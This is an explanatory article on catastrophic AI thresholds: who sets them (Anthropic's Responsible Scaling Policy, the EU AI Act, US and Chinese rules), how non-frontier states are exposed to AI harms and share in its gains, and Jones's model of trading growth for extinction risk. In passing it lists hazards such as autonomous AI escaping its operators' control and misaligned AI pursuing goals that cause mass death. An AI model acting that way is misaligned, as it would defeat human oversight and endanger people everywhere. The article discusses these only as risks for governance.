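# Would Broader International Participation Tighten or Loosen Catastrophic AI Thresholds?

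## Who sets catastrophic AI thresholds, and what tighter and looser mean

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write software, carry out long tasks on their own and answer specialist questions in fields such as virology. A catastrophic threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must restrict, withhold or stop such a system because it could cause mass harm. A few companies and governments, mostly in the United States and China, set these thresholds. Most states develop no frontier AI. These non-frontier states, some rich and many poor, would share in the damage from a threshold set too high and in the lost benefits from one set too low.

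No forum has yet let those states set a threshold, so whether their participation would make thresholds stricter or laxer can only be forecast from argument, stated positions and precedent. Advocates of wider participation sometimes treat fairness and safety as one thing. For example, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, told delegates at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that a safety standard set by a few is neither accountable nor safe, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The claim about accountability is hard to dispute, but the claim about safety needs an argument, because 190 governments could accountably agree on a laxer limit than a cautious company would have chosen for itself.

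### A threshold in one company's rules

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published its thresholds since 2023. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For models past that point, Anthropic maintains classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, vetting for users exempt from the screening, bounties for people who find a way around it, and extra security. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and deploy a new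 chemical or biological agent with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

Crossing either line brings restrictions. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop, though the company keeps the right to.

Another threshold concerns AI that does AI research. It is crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power behind a model triples and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing power achieves, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Clarifying a definition can move a threshold as much as changing a number can. In April 2026 the company reworded this one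 because readers could take the earlier text to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar, according to the version history from Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic also decides for itself whether its models have crossed its thresholds. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It admitted in the same notice that ruling this out was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

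None of this amounts to a red line, which would prohibit an AI capability, behaviour or use whatever its expected benefits. Anthropic instead explains in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) considers the absence of red lines the real deficit in global AI governance, especially for AI that people could neither control nor contain.

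### Who sets the limits in late 2026

Catastrophic AI thresholds are set mostly by companies. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from every region. The panel observes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but that they define those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation and no outside verification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that outside evaluators with employee-like access now work with the company. They can check whether Anthropic keeps to its thresholds, but Anthropic still writes them.

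The European Union has gone furthest in turning such limits into law. Its AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such risk once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure computing effort. The EU does not fit neatly into a division between those who set limits and those who live under them. Very few of the developers it regulates are European, but it has a say because they want to sell in its market. Few other non-frontier states have that leverage.

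The United States federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and gives no purpose for the 30 days except to identify which models it covers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Writing for the news site Axios, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly, saying that companies were to press ahead,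 project optimism and police themselves.

China's limits are harder to determine from outside. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, the Chinese standards committee TC260 has a dedicated tier for advanced systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea uses about the same figure as a reference point, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable one. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, has a framework under which developers test for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The article describes an emerging consensus. If one exists, it concerns which models deserve a closer look. A model that passes 10²⁶ FLOP faces paperwork and tests, but none of these governments has named a level at which development must stop.

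The two governments have also begun to deal with each other directly. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China.

### Who is absent

In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Computing power is even more concentrated. According to the UN panel, 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China, and 10% is everywhere else.

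The panel also cites a figure from the UN's trade and development body: 118 countries, most of them in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania), take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Officials and campaigners often repeat this number. The UN's AI Advisory Body arrived at it in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) by choosing seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and counting their members. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and seven belonged to all. Chesterman, who worked on the report, notes that those seven were the members of the G7. The count left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. It therefore shows that many countries were excluded from a set of groups founded mostly by rich countries, but not that they had no say in AI governance.

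The number also predates the widest forum, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which the General Assembly created in 2025 and which is open to every member state. Delegations from 163 countries attended its opening session in Geneva in July 2026, so most of the 118 must have been there. It meets again in New York in May 2027 to exchange practices and look for common approaches, but it has no power to set a limit. Governments have also discussed frontier AI at summits in Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), though by Paris, in Chesterman's account, the agenda had shifted from safety to something that many participants likened to a trade show.

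Being present would not be enough in any case. At the Geneva session, a Costa Rican co-chair argued that concentrated infrastructure also concentrates evidence, because whoever has the computing power influences which risks get measured, which tests count and which institutions may certify that a system is safe. The scientific panel writes that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A Belgian or Canadian regulator who wanted to dispute Anthropic's reading of its own biology tests might struggle almost as much as a Kenyan one.

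### What makes a limit tight or loose

A limit can be tighter or looser in at least five ways, and a single negotiation can tighten it in some ways while loosening it in others.

Thresholds differ most obviously in the level at which they apply. A lower computing threshold is tighter, so the EU's line at 10²⁵ FLOP covers models that took a tenth of the computation China's tier refers to. Comparing capability thresholds takes more judgement. A rule that applies once a model can help a science graduate build a known weapon takes effect earlier than one that applies only once the model can replace a world-leading specialist.

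A limit is also stricter, other things equal, if it covers more hazards. The GCSP article names four that recur in government documents: attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape their operators' control. The American executive order centres on cybersecurity, so it could handle that subject very well and still not address a model's usefulness to a bioterrorist.

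Limits also differ by the stage of a system's life at which they apply. A development-side limit restricts the creation of dangerous AI, for instance by capping the computing power anyone may use in training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a far-reaching limit of this kind, under which states would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. A diffusion-side limit restricts who may obtain AI, for instance through export controls on chips or a ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and allow anyone who has them to run and alter it. Release rules such as pre-release testing fall between the two. The distinction matters a good deal for non-frontier states, because a government with no AI laboratory loses little directly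 from a training cap but may lose a lot from a chip embargo. The question of whether such a government wants "tighter limits" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind.

The limits also differ in whether they are binding. The EU's obligations are law, the White House accord is a promise, and a company can change its own policy whenever it chooses. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

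The last dial is compliance, which determines how much the other four matter. Nominal stringency is how strict a limit is as written: its level, the hazards it covers and whether it binds. Effective stringency is how much the limit restrains the developers able to cross it, given who joins and who complies. If every country except the United States and China had signed and obeyed a treaty with a very low threshold, then on the panel's figures for 2025 it would have reached the makers of 13 of the 107 notable models and the owners of a tenth of the computing power. A weaker rule that both of those countries enforced would have reached nearly all the rest. A vote of 150 states to 2 can therefore produce the strictest AI treaty ever written and change very little about what developers build, unless the 150 have some leverage over the other two.

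Anthropic's policy includes a strict limit that binds no one. Its table of thresholds lists what the company plans to do and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer have a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. The developer should also be able to rule out serious help to malicious insiders, including its own chief executive. But Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these industry recommendations unilaterally, and no rival is obliged to follow them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, notes that some of them were previously unilateral commitments by Anthropic.

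The company's reason also applies to states. If a careful developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over the result. Anthropic promises to hold to the industry standard in some circumstances where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. On this reasoning, a limit with wide coverage can be stricter than any limit a single party would accept alone. This is probably the best argument that more participants could mean more restraint, but it depends on developers and the states that control them taking part. It is much less clear whether adding states with no developers to restrain would have a similar effect.

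Rules can also become less strict in practice in ways that are harder to see. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so a safeguard that passes its tests in English may be weaker in Amharic, even if the rule is the same and everyone complies. The panel also finds that once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer has almost no way to prevent misuse, so a condition that it enforces through its own servers no longer applies.

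### What having a say could mean

"Participation", like "tighter", can mean several things. The weakest form is consultation, in which other states give their views and the usual parties decide. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, and then the G7 leaders adopted the declarations. Consultation can change a threshold only by persuading or embarrassing those who set it.

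Under a consensus rule, every state has a veto, which gives even a small country real power, but only to block a text. A government may use its veto because it finds the proposed limit too strict or too lax, or because it accepts the limit but wants something else in return for its signature. Under majority voting, no single state can block a text, and the outcome depends on what the states in the middle want. A frontier state that loses the vote may then decline to join, in which case the threshold's effective stringency may differ from its nominal stringency.

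States can also leave the general forum and form a coalition with its own rules. Willing states agree more easily, so these rules can be strict. How far they reach depends on what the members control, such as a large market, the supply of an essential component, or sites and electricity for data centres. The EU is the nearest existing example, but hardly any other group of non-frontier states could match the size of its market.

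The same national preferences could produce quite different results under these forms. If 100 governments favoured a strict limit and 20 opposed it, a majority vote would probably produce a strict text, consensus a weak text or none, and a coalition a strict text that the 20 had not joined.

### The baseline

Any claim that broader participation would tighten or loosen a threshold compares the limit set with the wider group involved to the limit that the frontier companies and the American and Chinese governments would have set alone by the same date. The second limit is the baseline. Today's rules are a poor substitute for it because they will change in the meantime.

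Thresholds moved both ways in 2026. Anthropic's February rewrite made some firm commitments conditional on what rivals do. In June, a few days after the executive order with its voluntary 30-day period, Trump signed a memorandum that tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. This does little to encourage companies to set their own limits. In September, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised working with the companies over regulating them.

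Company leaders were meanwhile asking for more restraint. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow improvements to their models so that work on the risks can keep up. The plan had three steps: evaluators inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination between the United States and China with export controls left in place. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. The November sequel outlines legislation on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI without people involved), and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build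 the technology first.

OpenAI wants to pace development as well, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

How much weight these proposals deserve is disputed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry should not police itself, and observes that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A leading company has reasons unrelated to safety to favor a slowdown. A binding limit would restrain developers equally well whatever the motive behind it, but Amodei's five principles are not binding so far because they are only an early outline of a possible law.

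People could easily credit or blame wider participation for changes that were coming anyway. If the companies carry out even half of what Amodei proposed, the baseline for 2027 or 2028 will be much stricter than the rules of early 2026, and a UN forum that endorsed the same limits would not have tightened them. If competition weakens the proposals, a forum that only held the companies to what they said in autumn 2026 would count as a tightening. The baseline also differs among those who set it. A non-frontier state that pressed for Amodei's five principles would be asking the US government for far more than it has been willing to impose, but asking Anthropic only for what its chief executive has already recommended.

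## Unequal exposure as a reason to want stricter limits

The simplest reason to expect non-frontier states to want strict thresholds is that a catastrophe could hurt them badly, while most of the profit from running the risk would go to someone else. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Catastrophic harm from AI crosses borders.
2. Non-frontier states are less able than frontier states to prevent that harm or absorb it.
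3. They receive a smaller part of the gains from AI.
4. They earn nothing from being the first to build a more powerful system.
5. So they should prefer stricter limits than developers do.

The argument for stricter limits depends on what economists call an externality, here a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer deciding how capable to make its next model weighs what it expects to earn against the harm it expects to suffer. If other people would suffer most of the harm, the developer will make the model more capable than the world as a whole would want.

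Suppose, using invented numbers, that one more increase in capability would bring the world $40 billion in benefits and $70 billion in expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability). The world should refuse it. A developer that captures half the benefits and bears a tenth of the harm expects to gain $20 billion and lose $7 billion, so it goes ahead. A country that gets 1% of the benefits and 2% of the harm expects to gain $0.4 billion and lose $1.4 billion, so it wants a limit.

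That country is not an impartial judge, though. If the previous increase had offered $60 billion in benefits and $50 billion in expected harm, the world should have accepted it, but the country would have objected because it would have received $0.6 billion of the benefits and $1 billion of the harm. A country with the opposite shares, 2% of the benefits and 1% of the harm, would have wanted even the increase that the world should refuse, because it would have received $0.8 billion in benefits and $0.7 billion in expected harm. It would still be stricter than the developer, whose share of the benefits is five times its share of the harm, so the conclusion as worded is fairly easy to satisfy. Whether a given state would want a limit at least as strict as the world needs depends on how its share of the harm compares with its share of the benefits.

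### Which harms cross borders

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses "catastrophic" only for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad, and hardly anything on that scale would stay within one country. This is a higher bar than most company policies set. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, covers much smaller disasters. An engineered virus could reach every continent by air, but a chemical attack would mostly harm the city where it happened.

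Attacks on infrastructure fall in between, because an attacker can target a single country's power grid or banks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains leave even well-governed states indirectly exposed, and that the states most at risk adopt AI made elsewhere and have little ability to audit it.

Human extinction is the only case in which everyone is equally exposed. A farmer in Malawi and an engineer in California would lose the same thing, and no hospital or firewall would help either of them. The argument that the farmer should want stricter limits than the engineer then rests entirely on unequal gains, since the engineer's company might make a fortune from taking the risk and the farmer would not.

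### Preventing and absorbing the harm

A government with no frontier developer can do little at home to prevent a dangerous model from being built or used. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that people can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and the data centres running the model may be outside the government's jurisdiction. This holds for Canada as much as for Kenya, but the two countries differ much more in their ability to absorb harm.

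The best figures on this are for pandemics. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, and their political and economic risks. Using its 2021 data, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Socioeconomic inequality and decomposition of core capacity in global health security*, calculated average scores of 50.7 for high-income countries, 39.9 for upper-middle-income countries and 26.4 for low-income countries. The gap between rich and poor was widest in prevention, which also had the lowest average worldwide (28.5). The researchers add that rich countries dominated the market for tests, protective equipment, treatments and especially vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a poor country's ability to cope depended partly on how soon it could get these supplies.

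The United States had the highest score, 75.9, but the next four countries were Australia, Finland, Canada and Thailand (Fortune, 2021), none of them a leader in frontier AI. Being outside the AI frontier is therefore a weak indicator of vulnerability. Poverty is a better one, though Thailand's high score shows that it is also imperfect.

High scores also did not guarantee good results. When the 2021 index came out, the United States had recorded close to 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country, according to Devex (2021). Its large population explains part of that, but a country can have excellent laboratories and still handle an outbreak badly. *Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review of nine studies, examined a different set of scores, which governments assign to themselves. It found that higher scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, though some high-scoring countries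 were exceptions. Rich countries are therefore probably less vulnerable than poor ones, but the index may overstate the difference.

Wang and colleagues also broke the inequality down by factor. Coverage of basic health services accounted for 57% of it and national income for 45%, while other factors slightly reduced it. These are statistical associations, but they suggest that a government worried about an engineered pandemic could reduce its exposure by paying for clinics, which would also help against malaria and measles. It might reasonably prefer that to years of negotiating an AI treaty.

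Unlike with pandemics, the poorest countries may not be the most exposed to cyberattacks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures from the UN's telecommunications agency showing that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. The share is 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. These figures measure how much there is to attack, but not how well countries defend it. A country that does little business online has less for an attacker to break, but it may also have few specialists to repair the damage. The worst placed are probably middle-income countries that have moved payments and public services online faster than they have trained people to protect them.

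### Who gets the gains

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of the year. National rates of use do not follow frontier AI development. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, while the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%.

Counting users hides most of the inequality, because some people use AI far more than others. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025, visits to ChatGPT per internet user were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) valued the working time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of world output. On their index of how concentrated those savings are across occupations,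 high-income economies average 0.4 to 0.5, while developing economies come close to 1, meaning nearly all the value arises in a small group of professionals. Their data come from Anthropic's usage index, which would miss people who rely on cheaper Chinese models.

Projections of future gains are also unequal, though less so. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), scales each region's productivity gain by how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared its institutions and workers are, and how freely it can obtain the technology. It then uses these gains in a model of the world economy, with one optimistic and one cautious assumption about productivity. The table gives the increase in output after ten years when every region has unrestricted access.

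| Region | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Both assumptions look modest by the standards of late 2026, so the ratios are more informative than the levels. Relative to the size of their economies, low-income countries gain half as much as the United States, and they gain far less in dollars. Rich non-frontier states gain nearly as much as the United States does. If export restrictions halved the productivity gains in poorer countries, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries.

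The gap could also change. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) predicts that it will widen at first, because poorer economies adopt AI later and face a higher cost of capital. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) suggests that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the capacity to use new knowledge productively. Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* reports a World Trade Organization projection in which poorer economies catch up, but only with deliberate effort. A country that caught up would have less reason to want strict limits.

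When harm and gains are considered together, the argument for stricter limits is strongest for low-income countries and weakest for countries such as Finland and Canada, which have strong health systems and large expected gains. But even the poorest countries can expect smaller gains, and each extra dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. How much risk such a country would accept for growth is a separate calculation.

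### Nothing to win from being first

The premise about racing is the strongest. As *Against racing to AGI* observes, racing makes risk reduction a lower priority than building the technology first. This makes a catastrophe more likely. A state with no developer in the race bears that added risk with no chance of winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm all the players, unlike the usual externality, where an outsider bears all the harm. In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe still doesn't stop them from racing. Roughly, a company that expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway faces the danger whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its decision. A non-frontier state has no company in the race and no rival to beat, so it can want everyone to stop. It could therefore prefer stricter limits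 even against extinction, where its people are no more exposed than anyone else's.

There are exceptions. South Korea sells memory chips to the racers and the Netherlands sells the machines that make advanced chips, so both profit from the race without leading it. Some poorer countries host data centres or supply workers who label training data. An ally that depends on the United States for its defence may care almost as much as Washington does about staying ahead of China.

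### What Abungu's two papers argue

Cecil Abungu, a Kenya-linked legal researcher who coordinates the ILINA Program, has led the most direct attempt to make this case to the Global South. The 2024 paper with Iradukunda and others, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, defines highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable work at or above human level. It describes six ways in which such systems could harm developing countries in particular:

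- They could remove the advantage of cheap labour, as companies automate work that they now send abroad.
- They could make armed conflict more destructive, including through new biological weapons. Foreign powers already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and could supply AI weapons in the same way.
- They could help repressive governments stay in power where courts and civil society are weak.
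- They could manipulate people, especially where trust in technology is high and schooling is limited.
- They could entrench Western values at the expense of local cultures.
- They could pursue goals that conflict with human values and cause mass death, possibly extinction.

Most of these harms would continue under a stricter catastrophic threshold of the kind companies now use. Biological weapons and misaligned AI are the clearest exceptions. A tighter rule on biological weapons would not save a call-centre worker's job or protect a Ugandan journalist from police surveillance. A cap on development would slow all six harms, but also the benefits. The paper therefore makes a better case for slower AI, or for red lines around surveillance and manipulation, than for lowering existing thresholds. On misaligned AI, Abungu and colleagues argue from justice as well as vulnerability, saying that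 mass death is especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits.

In an earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that some of these countries could affect the outcome, because they may host the computers that train dangerous models, employ the people whose feedback shapes them, or have developers able to modify published ones. They also argue that developing countries have changed international rules by uniting behind a narrative. At the 2015 Paris climate negotiations, India led the case that cutting emissions must not hold back poorer economies. The resulting agreement told developed countries to lead with economy-wide cuts and only encouraged developing countries to move towards them.

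The same thing could happen with AI. The paper warns that if governments in the Global South came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, they might support weaker international rules and loosen their own data and labour laws to attract developers. It finds early signs of this in African national strategies and in a 2018 report that urged African countries to adopt AI for growth.

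Lenient climate terms for developing countries left a large amount of pollution unrestrained, because India was the world's third-largest emitter. Very little frontier AI would escape restraint if countries with no frontier developers received similar terms. These countries could ask for a strict limit on American and Chinese companies and an exemption for themselves, and the exemption would hardly weaken the limit until one of them caught up. Wanting AI for development is therefore more compatible with wanting strict limits at the frontier than the climate precedent suggests, provided the limits do not also cut off access to the models those countries want to use.

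### From an interest to a position

The main objection to the exposure argument is that, even if its premises are true, a country's interest in strict thresholds does not become its position if the government fails to recognize that interest or ranks other things higher.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. *Astra* (2026), a white paper on AI risks in India, sorts them into 37 classes and excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in the country's current circumstances. This is reasonable for a paper about software used in schools and lending, and it is not government policy. Still, officials who learn about AI risk from such work will not learn about thresholds. The African Union's strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, groups risks under four headings, none of which is catastrophe.

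Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the July 2026 Geneva dialogue, told UN News before the event that developing countries fear being left behind so quickly that they could never catch up (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, said more governments needed to understand how AI might develop.

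Fan and Nguyen's finding about concentration may make the problem worse. In a poor country, the few professionals who benefit from AI probably include many of the people who advise ministers about it. The farmers and factory workers who would suffer most from a pandemic have less to do with AI and less access to those ministers.

These governments aren't necessarily making a mistake. A health minister with too little money for existing diseases has good reason to put them ahead of one that might emerge later. But because of such priorities, a forecast based on interests alone will overstate how many governments would push for strict limits.

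The 2023 paper gives an example of countries turning an interest into a negotiating position. In the 1990s, world trade rules required countries to grant patents on medicines for at least 20 years. HIV was spreading through South Africa, Brazil and other developing countries, and patients needed cheaper drugs. Led by South Africa, the African Group at the World Trade Organization and other developing countries asked for a special meeting in 2001. That November, all the members adopted a declaration confirming that governments could license cheaper copies. A 2003 decision let countries that could not make the drugs import them.

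Those governments could see the harm in their own hospitals and name the rule that was making it worse. They also had a specific demand and a coalition to press it. For AI thresholds, the CIGI paper proposes expert groups focused on highly capable AI, and coalitions to press companies and Western governments. Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest briefing senior officials and bringing their countries into negotiations from the start. These steps could supply the knowledge and the coalition. Governments would also need a demand concrete enough to negotiate over, such as outside testing before a model crosses a named threshold, and some assurance that supporting it would not make them lose access to useful AI.

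Visible harm is much harder to supply. A serious AI-assisted attack on a non-frontier state, or a well-documented near miss, would probably move governments more than briefings would. But governments adopted the 2001 declaration after HIV had been killing people for two decades, and a catastrophic AI threshold has to be in place before the catastrophe.

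## How much catastrophic risk a poorer country would accept for growth

A family living on a few dollars a day might reasonably accept a danger that a comfortable family would refuse, if the reward were a much better life. A government representing such families could want laxer limits on AI than rich countries do, even though a catastrophe would hurt its people more. Its preference would depend on how much danger the extra income is worth, which economists have a standard way of estimating.

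### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied it to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024; working paper, 2023). He imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but might kill everyone, and asks when people should switch it off.

Each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction. Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American rate. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). In this simplified model, all the growth and risk occur at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year.

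One more year of running the AI therefore adds g to consumption and brings a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs a price for life. He uses v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as

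δ · v(c) ≤ g

For the average American, the highest acceptable risk is 10% divided by 6, or 1.67% a year. As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar adds less to their lives and another year of life adds more. Eventually δ · v(c) equals g, and they should stop accepting the risk for more growth.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow indefinitely. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a fixed limit.

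The choice of utility function makes a large difference. If the annual risk is 1%, people should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. With log utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total extinction risk has been 33%. With γ = 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has been 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, people should never switch the AI on in either case, because 2% times the starting v of 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth rate. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", so these results aren't estimates of how dangerous AI is.

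In a short passage on inequality, Jones adds that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards because an extra dollar is worth more to them. He gives no figures, but his model implies some. With log utility, v is about 3.7 (6 plus the natural logarithm of 0.1) in a country with a tenth of American consumption. At an annual extinction risk of 2%, which Americans should refuse, that country would run the AI for 13 years and accept a 23% cumulative chance of extinction.

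### When only part of the growth arrives

That result assumes that AI makes the poorer country grow as fast as the United States. The extension that follows drops the assumption; it is this reference's own and does not appear in Jones's paper. Let s be a country's benefit share, so that its consumption grows at s · g instead of g. The highest annual risk it should accept becomes

s · g / v(c)

If the United States gets the full 10%, its limit stays at 1.67%. The country with a tenth of American consumption would accept 2.70% if it also got the full benefit, and 1.35% if it got half. It would want a stricter limit than the United States only if it got less than about 62% of the full benefit (3.7 divided by 6). The growth rate cancels out of that comparison, so the break-even share is the same whether AI adds 10% a year or 3%. If the United States also got less than the full benefit, the comparison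 would depend on the ratio between the two countries' shares.

| Consumption (US = 100%) | v with log utility | Highest acceptable annual risk, full benefits | Break-even share, log utility | Break-even share, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 1.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 5.3 | 1.88% | 88% | 42% |
| 30% | 4.8 | 2.09% | 80% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.70% | 62% | model fails |
| 2% | 2.1 | 4.79% | 35% | model fails |

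The bottom row is plausible, since Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. It also counts against the argument from unequal exposure, which looked strongest for those countries. If low-income countries get about half the American gain relative to the size of their economies, as the IMF projects, a country at a tenth of American consumption would want a stricter limit than Americans do, while a country at a fiftieth would want a looser one.

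The same formula can account for differences in exposure. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. So δ can also stand for one person's yearly risk of dying in a smaller AI catastrophe, which can differ between countries. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill people in the poorer country at twice the American rate. With full benefits, that country would still accept a 2.70% risk to its own people, but this now corresponds to a 1.35% risk to Americans, so it would want the stricter limit. A country with a tenth of American consumption would start to want the stricter limit when its people were about 1.6 times as likely to die as Americans. Exposure to extinction is the same everywhere, so in that case only the poorer country's share of the benefits can make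 it want the stricter limit.

Average Americans do not set the thresholds, though. A shareholder in a frontier company might consume ten times as much as the average American and see that consumption grow by 30% a year if AI succeeded. With log utility, the shareholder's v is 8.3 and the highest acceptable risk is 3.6% a year. These figures are invented, but they show how a poor country could want a laxer limit than the American public and still a stricter one than the owners of frontier companies.

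### How much hangs on the utility function

When γ is 2 (the last column of the table), v falls to 1.1 for a country at 30% of American consumption, and the country would want the stricter limit only if it got less than about 18% of the benefit. With full benefits it would accept an annual extinction risk of 9%, and it is hard to believe that any population would do so.

Economists usually consider γ = 2 the cautious assumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay heavily to reduce extinction risk from AI that could do every job, and might choose not to build it if the risk could not be brought to zero. This result fails only if utility has no upper limit. But the assumption that makes humanity as a whole cautious also widens the gap between the risks rich and poor countries would accept. With γ = 2, v rises steeply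 as people get richer than Americans are now, and falls just as steeply as they get poorer.

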